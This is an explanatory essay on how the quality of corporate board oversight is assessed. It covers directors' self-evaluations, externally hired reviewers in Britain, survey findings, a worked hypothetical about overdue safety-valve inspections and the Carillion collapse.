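# Board effectiveness evaluations and how the quality of board oversight can be assessed

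## What boards are for and what it means to assess them

A board effectiveness evaluation assesses how well a company's board of directors does its work. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 U.S. Board Index* (2025), 99% of boards in the S&P 500, an index of large listed American companies, report some kind of yearly evaluation, and 27% disclose that an outside party helped to run it.

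Bank supervisors also examine boards, rating firms score them, and after a disaster investigators and judges ask what the directors knew. Most of these assessors care mainly about oversight, the board's work of finding out what management is doing about a matter, questioning it, and changing it where needed. The same concern now extends to the companies that train the most capable AI models, whose boards may have to oversee how management handles dangers that have not yet occurred.

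### The parts of a board

A board is a small group of people, normally elected by the shareholders, who hold final authority over a company. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, a company's affairs "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". At a large company, executives manage the business under the board's direction. In *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware describes the directors' task as managing the company or overseeing its management. Britain's Cadbury Committee similarly said in 1992 that boards are responsible for governing their companies, while shareholders appoint the directors and auditors and satisfy themselves that a suitable governance structure exists (reproduced by the law firm White & Case, 2024).

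Managers run the company day to day, deciding such things as how many inspectors a plant employs and which repairs can wait until spring. Under the OECD's principles of corporate governance, which serve as an international standard, the board guides strategy, oversees how the company manages risk, and chooses, monitors and, if necessary, replaces the top executives. Some countries split the board's work between a supervisory board with no executives and a management board made up entirely of executives. Others, including Britain and the United States, seat executives and outsiders on a single board.

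An independent director is a board member who is not an executive and has no material tie to the company. Independence matters most when the board decides something in which executives have a personal stake, such as their pay or whether they made a mistake. The same person can lead the board as chair and the company as chief executive, although the OECD regards separating the two posts as good practice. Among S&P 500 boards, 42% now have an independent chair, up from 9% in 2004. Committees of directors do much of the board's detailed work. An audit committee oversees the accounts and financial controls, a nomination committee finds new directors, a remuneration committee handles executive pay, and some companies also have a risk committee. The full board remains responsible for what its committees do.

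Outside directors do all this part-time. The headhunting firm Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) puts the average age of sitting independent directors at 63.8, and 54% of this year's new directors had already retired. Average pay is $336,352. For *Corporate directors' implicit theories of the roles and duties of boards* (2021), Boivie, Withers and colleagues interviewed 50 directors and executives. One director summed up the job by saying, "They make $300,000 a year, they go to five meetings a year", and wondered whether anyone could realistically hold such people responsible when something went badly wrong.

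### Where directors get their information

Outside directors attend only a handful of meetings a year and learn about the company mostly from papers that its managers write. Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which publishes the country's corporate governance code, accepts this reliance on managers and tries to make it work. Under the FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024), the chief executive must ensure that management gives directors accurate, timely and clear information, and directors should press for more where the papers fall short. The OECD acknowledges that outside directors typically lack managers' access to information, and suggests giving them access to people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, as well as outside advice at the company's expense. These measures help a director who already suspects something, but they are much less useful for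 finding a problem that nobody has mentioned.

Managers can select what the board sees without being dishonest. A company with thousands of employees produces far more information than its directors could read, so somebody has to decide what goes into the board's papers, and the managers whose work the papers describe are best placed to do it. Delaware law protects directors who reasonably and in good faith rely on company records and officers' reports, and the online casebook H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* adds that nobody can expect directors to verify every detail.

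Some scholars conclude that boards cannot really monitor management. Boivie, Bednar and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research in *Are boards designed to fail?* and argued that even able, motivated directors are hindered by the size and complexity of the company, the demands of their other jobs, infrequent meetings, habits of deference and a powerful chief executive. They suggest that some firms may be "too big to monitor". *Corporate Boards Stop Expecting the Impossible* (2016), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, draws the lesson that anyone judging a board should expect less monitoring from it and look harder at its advice and its handling of occasional large decisions, such as replacing the chief executive.

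Directors seem to agree. In more than 1,000 pages of interview transcripts, Boivie and Withers's team found no director who used the word "monitoring" to describe the job. Most saw themselves as strategic partners of the chief executive, and several thought it impossible to stop a determined fraud. The directors were describing their own work, and the researchers had found them largely through executive education centres and personal referrals. The researchers also note that some monitoring does go on, whatever directors call it.

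The pessimists have a strong case that ten part-time directors cannot continuously watch every risk in a large company. Their case is weaker against a more modest demand, because directors can pick out the one or two risks that might kill people or destroy the firm, and follow those.

### Structure, process, behaviour and outcomes

An assessor can judge a board's oversight by looking at four things, and a board can easily do well on some of them and poorly on others. Suppose that a chemical company has fallen behind on inspecting the relief valves that stop its storage tanks from bursting. A plant's head of safety reports the backlog, and the report reaches the board.

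Structure is who sits on the board and how its members divide the work. It is the easiest of the four to observe because companies publish it. For example, 80% of S&P 500 boards now disclose a skills matrix, a table of each director's expertise, up from 38% in 2020. Suppose eight of the chemical company's ten directors are independent, one of them used to run a refinery, and the board has a safety committee. Even with this excellent structure, the director who ran the refinery may never see the backlog if it reaches the committee as one line on page 180 of its papers.

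Totals can also mislead when the necessary qualities are split among directors. A board might have one director who understands valves but is an old friend of the chief executive, and another who is fiercely independent but knows nothing about chemicals. Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) argue that this is not enough. They propose that the presence of a single director who has all the necessary qualities would predict a board's efficacy better than the customary descriptions of boards do. They offer this as a proposition for others to test, so it is a reason to doubt the customary measures but not yet a better measure.

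Process covers agendas, papers and meeting time. In another version of the case, the paper on the valves arrives a week early, gives the exact number overdue and gets forty minutes of discussion. The minutes record that the directors considered the matter and noted management's plan to clear the backlog by the end of the year. An assessor reading the file would find little to criticise, even if no director had asked whether the overdue valves were on the tanks with the most toxic contents or whether the plant should keep running in the meantime.

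Behaviour means what directors do with the information, including the questions they ask, the answers they refuse to accept and the decisions that change as a result. Oversight can be good even when structure and process are both poor. Suppose a second company has the same backlog, but its chief executive also chairs the board, it has no safety committee, and directors receive a paper with little detail on the morning of the meeting. One director asks which tanks are affected, finds "by the end of the year" too vague, and telephones the plant's head of safety. The board then orders two tanks out of service until engineers have checked them.

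Of the four, behaviour comes closest to what oversight means, but it is also the hardest to observe. Interviews by Boivie and colleagues help explain why. Directors told them that boards almost never vote down a management proposal. One executive described taking a draft strategy to directors one at a time and changing it before the full board met. A reader of the minutes therefore cannot tell from a unanimous vote whether the board never looked at the plan or had already rewritten it. Boards also hold executive sessions, where directors meet without executives, or with only the chief executive, and nobody keeps a record. One executive preferred to discuss acquisitions there "because I don't want to minute it".

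Everybody ultimately cares about outcomes, meaning what happened afterwards, but in any single case they are weak evidence about the board. The first company's neglected valves might hold for a decade, and the second might have a fire next month from a fault that no one had reported. Outcomes also come too late to help the people who were hurt. Perhaps for these reasons, the FRC's suggested topics for a board review include the mix of skills, the timing of papers and the quality of discussion, but not whether the risks that the directors discussed came to pass.

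### What makes a verdict trustworthy

An assessment is reliable if two assessors, or the same assessor on two occasions, would reach the same verdict on the same board. Two assessors will almost always agree on the number of independent directors, but after sitting through the same meeting they may well disagree about whether a question was searching or merely polite. Assessors may therefore agree least about the evidence that bears most directly on oversight.

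Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts the outcomes it is supposed to forecast. A measure must be reliable to forecast well, because verdicts that vary at random from one assessor to the next cannot forecast much. But even a perfectly reliable measure can forecast nothing, as might be true of the number of independent directors.

Predictive validity is very hard to establish when the events being predicted are rare. Suppose a rating sorts 1,000 companies into two equal halves, and the badly rated half has twice the risk of a serious accident, 2% a year against 1%. After a year, one would expect ten accidents in the badly rated half and five in the other. But if the rating were worthless and fifteen accidents fell at random across the two halves, a split at least that uneven would still occur about three times in ten.

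Assurance is an outside opinion that third parties are meant to be able to rely on, such as an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts. An investor who has never seen the books can rely on that opinion because the auditor has tested the accounts against published standards. There is no equivalent standard for boards. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Review of the effectiveness of independent board evaluation* (2021), which the British government requested, found no evidence that any particular method of reviewing a board is a reliable indicator of quality. The Institute recommended dropping the word "evaluation" because it implies an objective standard for judging every board, and the FRC now uses the term "board performance review".

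### Helping the board or informing outsiders

A board can commission an assessment to get better at its job, but outsiders may want one to find out whether the board is doing that job well. When the Chartered Governance Institute asked which of these purposes a review served, a large majority of respondents chose improvement, and many warned that using reviews to assure outsiders would make directors less open with the reviewer.

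Boards need candour from their directors to improve, and directors are less likely to be candid when outsiders will read the result. Suppose a director of the chemical company thinks the chair hurried the discussion of the valves because the chief executive was getting irritated. She will probably tell a reviewer so if the remark stays inside the boardroom, and the chair may then run the next meeting differently. But if the review will be published, her remark will reach investors, journalists and perhaps the lawyers of somebody injured at the plant, so she has a strong reason to call the discussion constructive instead.

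Outsiders, by contrast, need the findings published, with enough detail about the method to show whether the review was serious. A shareholder deciding whether to re-elect the chair learns nothing from a frank report that never leaves the company, and neither does a family living next to the tanks. The Institute itself concedes that a review reassures outsiders only if the company is sufficiently open about how it was done and what came of it. The Institute consulted companies and reviewers as well as investors, and companies and reviewers have their own reasons to prefer unpublished verdicts, but their point about candour is still sound. The usual compromise is a private review followed by a public summary that the company writes for its annual report.

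A company can control what an assessor sees of its board, as well as what outsiders read about it. The board's membership is public, but its papers and minutes belong to the company and its discussions are private. When a British company hires an outside reviewer, as the UK code expects larger listed companies to do every three years, the chair agrees the scope of the review and arranges access to papers and meetings, even though the chair's own conduct is under review. Supervisors and courts can compel a company to hand over documents, but they can't obtain a record of a discussion if none was made. For any method of judging a board, it therefore matters whether the evidence shows what the directors actually did and who decided that the assessor could see it.

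## Directors judging their own boards

The most common assessment of a board is a self-evaluation, which its directors usually carry out once a year and in private. The directors choose the questions, answer them and decide who may read the results. An honest self-evaluation could be very good evidence, because directors know things that an outsider can't easily learn, such as who dominates the discussion and which subjects the chair hurries through. But honesty is harder when directors are grading themselves and colleagues they will sit beside at the next meeting.

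### What the stock exchanges require

The board of a company that lists its shares on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) must evaluate itself "at least annually to determine whether it and its committees are functioning effectively". The book chapter *Assessing Board Performance* traces the rule to public outrage over the scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Tyco. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, approved the final text in November 2003 (NYSE, 2003). According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the nominating committee's written charter must also provide for a yearly evaluation of the committee's performance. A company does not need this committee if one shareholder or group holds more than half the votes, but the exemption, as the SEC sets it out, does not cover the board's self-evaluation.

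The exchange leaves almost everything else to the board. Griffin and Hamilton (2017) point out in *How Boards Can Self Evaluate* that it gives no guidance on what an evaluation should cover. A board may leave out individual directors, do without outside help and keep the results private. The requirement also does not define "functioning effectively", so a board complies by asking itself whether it is doing so, whatever the answer and whether or not anyone acts on it.

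Nasdaq, the other large American exchange, had no such rule as of 2018, according to the law firm Venable's *Annual Board Self-Evaluations*, but evaluations were already general practice among public companies. Pressure from investors' advisers may be part of the reason. Venable notes that when Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises shareholders on how to vote, scores a company's governance, it considers whether the company discloses a policy of yearly evaluations. Its rival Glass Lewis also favours them.

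### How a self-evaluation works

The nominating committee, which many companies call the governance committee, normally runs the board's evaluation. The accounting firm EY found that 69% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, disclosed that this committee ran the evaluation, either alone or with the board's chair or lead independent director. Kelley Drye's *Checklist of Routine Annual Activities To Be Completed By NYSE-Listed Companies* has the committee evaluate itself and lead the full board's self-assessment each year.

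The general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, or an outside law firm often does much of the work of a board evaluation. According to *How Board Evaluations Fall Short*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Taylor Griffin, David Larcker and two colleagues, the lawyer usually starts with the board's structures and processes and works through a checklist of items that public companies have to review. Since a general counsel usually reports to the chief executive, directors may be sending their opinions of management to a member of management.

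At the chemical company that has fallen behind on inspecting its relief valves, the general counsel sends the ten directors a questionnaire in October. It may be adapted from a ready-made form such as the *Sample Board & Board Committee Self-Evaluation Form* (2007), which the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) intended to satisfy the NYSE rule. Directors score statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and can add comments. Most of the statements concern matters such as the timing of papers and the mix of skills. Some questionnaires go further. For example, Spencer Stuart (2025) suggests asking whether directors have a clear and unbiased set of facts about the company's performance and the actions behind it. The firm also warns that assessing the board as a whole can produce overly general results.

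Some boards also interview directors as part of the evaluation. The chair might spend half an hour with each director, which would give someone who used to run a refinery, for example, a chance to explain why the company's valves worry her. She may find that awkward if the chair cut short the board's discussion of them.

The general counsel then averages the scores, takes the names off the comments and condenses the results into a few pages for the governance committee. With only ten directors, anyone could guess who wrote about relief valves, so he turns her comment into a suggestion that the board consider allowing more time for operational matters. The full board discusses the summary for fifteen minutes. According to the minutes, the directors reviewed the results and concluded that the board and its committees were functioning effectively.

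Shareholders learn about the evaluation from the proxy statement, the document that a company sends them before its annual meeting. In one paragraph, the chemical company accurately explains that the board evaluates itself every year, that the governance committee leads the process and that directors discuss the findings. But a shareholder who reads the paragraph can't tell that a director brought up the valves, or that her comment had lost its meaning by the time it reached the board.

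### What directors and executives tell surveyors

In the summer of 2016 the Rock Center for Corporate Governance at Stanford University and The Miles Group, a consultancy, surveyed 187 directors of public and private companies. Some 89% said their board had the skills and experience to oversee the company. Of the companies that evaluated their boards, only 55% assessed individual directors, and only 36% of respondents thought their company did this very well.

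The same directors described behaviour that is hard to reconcile with this confidence. According to Posner, who summarised the results for the law firm Cooley, 53% agreed at least somewhat that board members hold back their views when managers are present, and 47% that their board reaches consensus too quickly. Fewer than half strongly believed that their board tolerates dissent. These answers are more directly relevant to oversight than the 89% figure.

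That survey was small and is now ten years old. The accounting and consulting firm PwC surveyed about 600 directors of American public companies for its *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), and 55% said at least one colleague on their board should be replaced. The figure was the same in 2025, and Posner gives 35% for 2016. Among those who wanted someone replaced, 39% cited insufficient expertise, up from 21% a year earlier, but only 36% said their boards considered skills gaps when planning for new directors.

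The 55% figure is better evidence that boards tolerate weak members than that weak members are common, because several directors may be complaining about the same colleague. If one director on a ten-member board never prepares, all nine of the others may say that somebody should go.

Directors were also critical of the evaluations themselves. In the same survey, 73% thought their board's process could improve and 49% found it insufficiently candid, according to the Spanish newspaper OKDIARIO's *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA*. PwC had asked directors to tick possible improvements and things that limit candour, so these percentages seem to count anyone who ticked at least one box, which is a low threshold for counting someone as critical. PwC reported a more direct criticism from its survey a year earlier, in which 78% did not believe that their process gave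 a complete picture of the board's performance. According to PwC's *Boards need to improve*, a summary of that 2025 survey, 73% said that their boards did not assess individual directors at all. This looks like a sharp decline in individual assessment since the Stanford survey, but the two samples differ and the questions probably did too.

In autumn 2025, PwC and The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed more than 500 executives. PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026) reports that 41% rated their board excellent or good, up from 29% in 2021, while 47% rated it fair and 12% poor. The answers depended heavily on how much contact the executive had with the board. The table combines PwC's ratings with the make-up of the sample, which comes from Morrison's *C-Suite Weighs in on Board Effectiveness* (2026).

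| Executive's contact with the board | Share of sample | Rated the board excellent or good |
|---|---|---|
| Is a member of the board | 11% | 95% |
| Attends every meeting | 10% | 71% |
| Attends most meetings | 17% | 45% |
| Attends some meetings | 42% | 26% |
| Deals mainly with committees | 13% | 21% |
| Rarely deals with the board | 6% | 17% |

PwC suggests that executives who are closer to the board have a more nuanced view of it. That may well explain part of the slope, since executives who rarely meet the directors have little to go on. The bottom row also represents only about thirty people. Closeness doesn't so easily explain the gap between the top two rows. Executives who attend every meeting hear most of what the directors hear, yet their approval rate is 24 points lower than that of executives who have a seat. The most likely reason is that board members are rating themselves,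 although executives without a seat may also resent being questioned. Without the executives who sit on boards, the overall approval rate would fall from 41% to roughly a third.

### Why high scores tell a board so little

Directors tend to rate their boards highly. In the Stanford survey, as Posner reports it, almost half of directors gave their board 4 out of 5 for effectiveness. In total, 75% called it very or extremely effective and 20% moderately effective, leaving about 5% who rated it lower. Many of these directors also said that their colleagues keep quiet in front of management, and it is hard to see how a board can do that and still be very effective at oversight. The high ratings alone would not prove that directors overrate their boards, because most boards could be good.

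Suppose that the chemical company's ten directors return these invented scores. Nobody gives a 1.

| Statement | Gave 5 | Gave 4 | Gave 3 | Gave 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board papers arrive in time to read properly | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| The board has the skills it needs | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Directors challenge management when they should | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| The board understands the company's main safety risks | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4.3 |
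| The chair allows enough time for difficult subjects | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4.3 |

The averages run from 4.3 to 4.6. One director who moves from 4 to 5 raises an average by 0.1, so three directors in a slightly better mood could lift the lowest average to the level of the highest. The only 2 is on safety, and it comes from the director who used to run a refinery, the only one who knows what an overdue relief valve can do. If she had given a 4, the safety average would have been 4.5. Her warning lowers it only to 4.3, the same as the average for the chair's timekeeping, which nobody is seriously unhappy about.

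The other nine may be sincere. A director who never noticed the backlog on page 180 of the papers has no reason to doubt that the board understands its safety risks, so he gives a 5. The less management tells the board, the fewer reasons directors have to mark the board down. In PwC's survey of executives, 32% said that management could help the board by being more open about key risks or internal problems. Their directors can't account for what they haven't been told when they score the board.

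A board's self-assessment score can fall as its oversight improves. Suppose a board finally spends an afternoon reviewing the safety of the company's valves and discovers how little it knew. Several directors might lower their safety rating to 3 the following year, and anyone comparing the two years' averages would wrongly conclude that the board's oversight of safety had got worse.

### Why the exercise becomes a formality

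Many directors don't take the process seriously. In 2021, 52% of directors in PwC's survey called their assessments a "check the box" exercise (Fortune, 2021), and in 2025 about half saw a lack of commitment from their board. Even lawyers who want boards to do the yearly evaluation well, writing on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, describe it as "sometimes numbingly repetitive".

The general counsel, like the directors, worries about lawsuits. If a tank burst, a questionnaire admitting that the board didn't understand its safety risks would look bad in court. The general counsel's job is to protect the company, which is a reason to prefer vague wording even though it makes the evaluation less useful.

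Collegiality probably does more damage, because it affects what directors say even when nobody is writing it down. PwC's *Board underperformance is at a breaking point* (2025) names collegiality and discomfort with hard conversations as cultural barriers to dealing with weak colleagues. Only 23% of directors in the Stanford survey strongly agreed that their board gives members direct, personal and constructive feedback. The way boards recruit may make this worse. In PwC's newest survey, 81% of directors said a candidate's fit with the board's culture and ways of working was very important, while 27% said the same of specialised expertise.

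Directors also seem to become more lenient the longer they serve. In PwC's 2016 survey, as reported by Posner, 39% of directors with two years' service or less wanted a colleague replaced, compared with 29% of those with more than ten years. The difference is consistent with friendship making directors gentler judges, but long-serving directors may instead have learned that quiet colleagues are more useful than they appear, or newcomers may have the long-serving directors in mind.

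A poor evaluation also goes unnoticed outside the company, because no one there has to review the questionnaires as an auditor reviews the accounts. A board that spends two days on frank interviews and one that spends fifteen minutes on a summary both meet the NYSE's requirement and can publish the same paragraph in the proxy statement. The careful board spends more time and creates more documents that could be used in a future lawsuit, but shareholders give it no credit for the extra work.

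### Whether a private evaluation can still do some good

Defenders of self-evaluation can accept much of this and still think it worthwhile, because an evaluation with inaccurate scores can still prompt a useful conversation. At the chemical company, a chair who read the answers one by one would notice the only 2, call the director who gave it and put the valves on the next agenda. Privacy helps by keeping directors candid.

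In PwC's 2016 survey, Posner reports, 49% of directors said that their boards had made changes as a result of a self-evaluation. Most of the changes were to committee membership or added expertise, and only 8% of directors reported a decision not to renominate a colleague. Changes at about half of boards are a respectable result for an exercise that takes a few hours a year, but they are weak evidence of better oversight, because a new committee member may not ask management better questions. The directors were also reporting on themselves, and some of the changes would surely have happened anyway. Finding out how many would require comparing boards that evaluate themselves with similar boards that don't, but almost all of the largest American companies have boards that do.

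In Mondaq's *The Habits Of Boards That Get It Right*, two advisers who have spent more than 25 years taking minutes in boardrooms interpret the surveys more favorably. They think directors' expectations of themselves are rising faster than their tools are improving. If so, directors could become more critical even as their boards improve. The rise in executives' approval since 2021 is consistent with that explanation, but it is equally consistent with executives coming to prefer boards that leave them alone.

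Neither directors nor executives seem to want to abandon board evaluations. In PwC's survey of executives, 56% wanted boards to use the results when planning for new directors, and 41% wanted a commitment to act on them. Among directors who think their process could improve, the most popular proposal, at 40%, was to have an independent third party run it. Among executives, 45% at companies with more than $10 billion in revenue favored this, compared with 19% at smaller companies. In 2025, only 22% of directors said their boards used outside help, but 81% of that group called their evaluation effective. PwC, which published these figures, also advises boards. Boards that pay for outside help may also have already taken evaluations seriously.

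## Outside reviewers hired by the board

Many directors and executives who are unhappy with their board's self-evaluation would like an outsider to run it, and large British companies already hire one regularly. An outside reviewer can criticize directors without having to work with them afterwards, and one who has watched many boards can compare them. But the board chooses the reviewer, pays the fee and decides what shareholders will read, so a tough review still depends on the board's willingness to commission one.

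### How outside reviews became normal in Britain

Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, a company must follow a provision or publish its reason for not doing so, an approach known as "comply or explain". Since 2003 the code has called for a "formal and rigorous annual evaluation" of the board, its committees and individual directors. A government-sponsored review by Derek Higgs had recommended the annual evaluation and suggested that outsiders could make it more objective. *Self or other* (Booth and Nordberg, 2020) notes that the 2003 code did not mention outsiders.

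The UK Corporate Governance Code added its provision on outside reviews in 2010, after the financial crisis had forced the government to take over all or part of three banks. Companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies listed in London, should have an external review at least every three years and disclose any other connection with the reviewer. In 2018 the Financial Reporting Council, worried that some reviews were not thorough, asked for fuller disclosure. Companies should now explain how they conducted the review, how much contact the reviewer had with the board and individual directors, the review's outcome, and how it will affect the board's membership. The 2024 Code keeps the three-year cycle and calls the exercise a board performance review.

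Nearly all large companies comply. If every FTSE 350 company had one external review in three years, about a third would report one in any given year, and the Chartered Governance Institute found that 38% did so in 2019. Across Europe, only 37.5% of listed companies had an external review even once in three years, according to figures the Institute cites from the voting adviser Minerva Analytics. Booth and Nordberg count more than 15 countries that now recommend outside help. The British directors they interviewed mostly accepted evaluation, while Norwegian directors in an earlier study were more sceptical. Booth and Nordberg suggest this may be because Norway's code does not specify yearly or external evaluations.

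### One review from tender to summary

The British food producer Cranswick had its latest external review in late 2025 and early 2026. According to Cranswick's *Board Performance Evaluation*, the chairman and the company secretary, who handles the board's papers and procedures, ran a tender with support from the non-executive directors, who are not part of management. They chose Ffion Hague of Independent Board Evaluation, who had no previous connection with Cranswick.

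Hague agreed the scope with the chairman, chief executive and company secretary. She interviewed every director in person, along with senior executives who often deal with the board, and asked the external auditors about the audit committee. She also read a range of board papers and sat in on the January meetings of the board and its committees. She looked only at the structure and membership of the committee on environmental and social matters, which the company had recently reorganised.

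Hague discussed her initial conclusions with the chairman before her report went to the other directors. She presented it to the board in March, and in May the directors approved a plan of action. Cranswick then published a summary, which Hague reviewed and approved.

A chair has good reasons to hear the findings first, such as correcting mistakes and preparing for a difficult discussion, but could also use the opportunity to soften the report. The Investment Association (2019), whose members manage investors' money and hold about a third of the value of Britain's listed companies, had heard of chairs who wanted to filter a report before the whole board saw it. Nothing suggests that this happened at Cranswick.

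The published findings are mostly positive but include some substantive criticism. Hague thought that the board should spend less time on operational matters and more on strategy and risk, and the board agreed to restructure its agendas. The summary is harder to interpret on challenge to management, the topic closest to oversight. It credits the board with "a good balance of challenge and support" but also lists greater clarity about how non-executives should balance support with robust challenge as an area for development. The directors may have been doing well and wanted to do better, or some of them may have rarely pressed management and this was a polite way of saying so. None of the five principal actions in the plan directly addresses the point, although more frequent meetings without executives might help.

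Even so, a Cranswick shareholder learns more than most. The Institute cites figures from the accounting firm Grant Thornton showing that only 46% of FTSE 350 companies outlined the outputs and actions from their board evaluations in 2020, slightly fewer than in 2018. Over the same period, however, the share giving a good or detailed explanation of how they did the evaluation rose from 41% to 51%.

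### What an outsider can see

Two companies that both report an external review may have bought very different services. In *Leading Diversity in the Boardroom*, Sealy, Tilbury and Vinnicombe (2017) interviewed 11 experienced reviewers, mainly about women on boards, and drew a crude distinction between procedural and behavioural reviews. Procedural reviews deal mostly with papers, committees and surveys, while behavioural reviews rely more on interviews and on watching directors together. The reviewers mentioned fees ranging from under £50,000 to well over £200,000.

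Behavioural reviewers notice things that would never appear in a questionnaire. One described a woman making a good point that nobody took up, and a man being praised for the same point half an hour later. Another said that directors with similar backgrounds "speak in half-sentences", but an outsider to the group makes them finish their thoughts. This matters for oversight because a manager's half-finished explanation is hard to question, and a director who knows the industry may not notice what is missing.

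At the chemical company with the overdue relief valves, a reviewer could pass on the former refinery manager's complaint about the hurried discussion without naming her. But if she kept quiet, and the valves were not on the agenda at the meeting the reviewer attended, the review might miss them. An expert on boards may not understand valves, and would have no particular reason to turn to page 180 of the board's papers.

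Directors also behave differently in front of a reviewer. Booth and Nordberg interviewed 17 directors, eight of whom had experience of external reviews. One said that colleagues had spoken up at an observed meeting "because they were being marked". Another recalled a chair who, just before the reviewer came in, reminded the directors what the chair expected of them. Most of these directors served on smaller companies' boards, and the researchers found them mainly through one author's contacts, so the interviews can't show how often this happens.

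Observing a single meeting is more useful for identifying a bad board than for confirming a good one. Directors who can't manage a searching discussion when they know they are being assessed are unlikely to manage one in private. A good discussion is weaker evidence, because the directors may have made an unusual effort for the reviewer.

Reviewers can also misread what they see. One director told Booth and Nordberg that a reviewer had joined the normal board dinner and reported that the directors seemed "a bit too friendly". The director thought board members could confront colleagues in a meeting and still be civil to them over dinner. The reviewer may have been right to worry about friendship among directors, but one dinner was weak evidence.

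### Who chooses the reviewer and who pays

Sealy and colleagues report that the chair and company secretary usually choose the form of the review. Chairs can also seek out reviewers who suit them. Some of the 11 reviewers refused to work with chairs who denied them papers or kept them out of meetings, while others looked for a compromise with the chair on access. Refusing protects the reviewer's reputation but does little for shareholders if the chair then hires someone else.

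Kieran Moynihan, who runs a firm that reviews boards, argues in the Institute of Directors (IoD) article *Board Effectiveness Reviews* that many chairs say they want a robust review but no longer want it once they receive it. He thinks some reviewers write gentle reports mainly so that the chair will recommend them to another chair. He estimates that a reviewer earns £50,000 to £100,000 for reviewing a company on the London market, and says that being blunt with chairs has lost his firm work. Moynihan and the IoD both sell board reviews, so they benefit if readers think other reviewers are too soft. But the incentive he describes is plausible, because companies most often found reviewers by word of mouth, according to a 2018 survey for a parliamentary group on corporate governance.

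The market is also concentrated. Two firms carried out 40% of the FTSE 350's external reviews in 2020, and one of them did more than a quarter. Companies used 32 reviewers in 2019, down from 51 in 2012. The Chartered Governance Institute suggests that less qualified reviewers may have been leaving the market. It is equally possible that some lost work because they asked questions that chairs disliked. A large firm can more easily afford to lose a client than someone who reviews one board a year, so concentration may make some reviewers more willing to criticize boards, but it also means that one firm's blind spots affect many boards.

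Reviewers who sell other services to the company have a further conflict of interest. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland says they may be tempted to go easy on the board to protect that income, or to find extra problems in the hope of being paid to fix them. Headhunters rarely review boards now because they and their clients have largely agreed to avoid the conflict. The Institute first proposed that companies should not buy unrelated services from their reviewers, but many respondents objected that a strict ban could prevent useful follow-up work. Some investors cared more about the relative size of the fees, since a firm could sell the review cheaply to win bigger contracts. The Institute settled for disclosure, and its later guidance, *Reporting on board performance reviews* (2023), recommends that a company state the review fee as a percentage of everything it pays the reviewer.

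Familiarity between reviewer and board is harder to limit. In its 2021 review, the Institute found no reliable data on how often companies rehired the same reviewer, although many reviewers said they stopped after two or three full reviews. Under the 2023 guidance, a company should explain how it protects the reviewer's independence once the relationship exceeds six years or two full reviews, whichever is shorter. This does not cover a chair who takes the same reviewer from one company to the next. The Institute heard that this was "not uncommon" and admitted that the chair might want either a robust assessment or "the exact opposite". It recommended disclosing these connections too.

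Shareholders could choose the reviewer instead, as they vote on a company's auditor. The Institute asked about this and found little support, even among investors. The Investment Association argued that the board is the client and should choose the reviewer who would work best with it. That makes sense if the review is meant to help directors improve, but less sense if shareholders also want to know how good the directors are.

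### Whether a reviewer should vouch for the board

The Chartered Governance Institute's view is that a reviewer identifies issues for the board to consider and does not provide assurance to outsiders. Respondents to its consultation said that if reviewers provided assurance, reviews would become backward-looking compliance exercises, directors would be less open with the reviewer, and outsiders would expect reviews to prevent future failures.

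The argument about openness is the strongest, since a reviewer depends on what directors are willing to say. The worry about false expectations is also sound, because a reviewer who spends a few days with a board can't guarantee its future conduct. The complaint about looking backwards is weaker. Investors find an auditor's opinion useful even though it covers last year's accounts. Knowing whether directors questioned management last year would likewise help someone judge the board's oversight.

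The opposing view is that a review should establish whether the board is effective, and that the published account should give outsiders assurance about the board's future performance. Not all investors want this much. The Investment Association agreed that the main purpose was improvement, but it wanted the reviewer to certify that the company's disclosures about the review were accurate. Investors would then at least know that the company had not changed the findings to make itself look better.

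Reviewers told the Institute about a few cases in which a company had not represented their views entirely accurately. Most of those consulted still opposed formal certification, partly because it might look like assurance. The Institute recommended that companies get the reviewer's agreement to any description of the reviewer's process or opinions, and confirm in the annual report that they have done so. Cranswick went further and had Hague approve the whole summary. But an approved summary can still leave out the most worrying finding, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

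The claim that a review provides no assurance is also hard to defend when companies use the review to reassure people. Readers who see that an outside specialist has found a board effective will naturally take some comfort from it, whatever the terms of the reviewer's contract.

### Carillion

Carillion, a construction company that also ran public services for the government, collapsed in January 2018. In its annual report, published ten months earlier, the company said that an outside firm's evaluation had shown its board, committees and directors were all still "highly effective". Blanchard-Smith, D'Silva and colleagues (2018), in *Response to the FRC Corporate governance consultation*, quote the passage and note that the directors had discussed the results in December 2016. The company also claimed to comply fully with the governance code.

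In July 2017 Carillion said it expected to set aside £845 million for losses on contracts. Its accounts for the first half of the year showed that net assets of £727 million had turned into net liabilities of £405 million. The collapse left debts of £7 billion and disrupted 450 public projects, according to the IoD.

After a parliamentary inquiry, the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy and Work and Pensions Committees (2018) called the chairman, Philip Green, "an unquestioning optimist when his role was to challenge". They also concluded, in a passage reproduced by The Construction Index, that the non-executives could offer no "remotely convincing evidence of their effective impact". The committees were writing after the collapse, when Green's optimism looked worse than it would have in 2016. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee, a tendency called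 hindsight bias. But a board reviewer should be able to notice a lack of challenge without knowing the outcome.

Some of the bad news already existed when the directors discussed their evaluation. Britain's financial markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, describes in *Carillion plc in liquidation* (2026) how the construction business kept a tally of "hard risks", which were sums that its forecasts included but its own managers thought it was unlikely to recover. In August and October 2016, the tally reported to two senior executives, including the chief executive, was about £172 million. By April 2017 it had passed £310 million.

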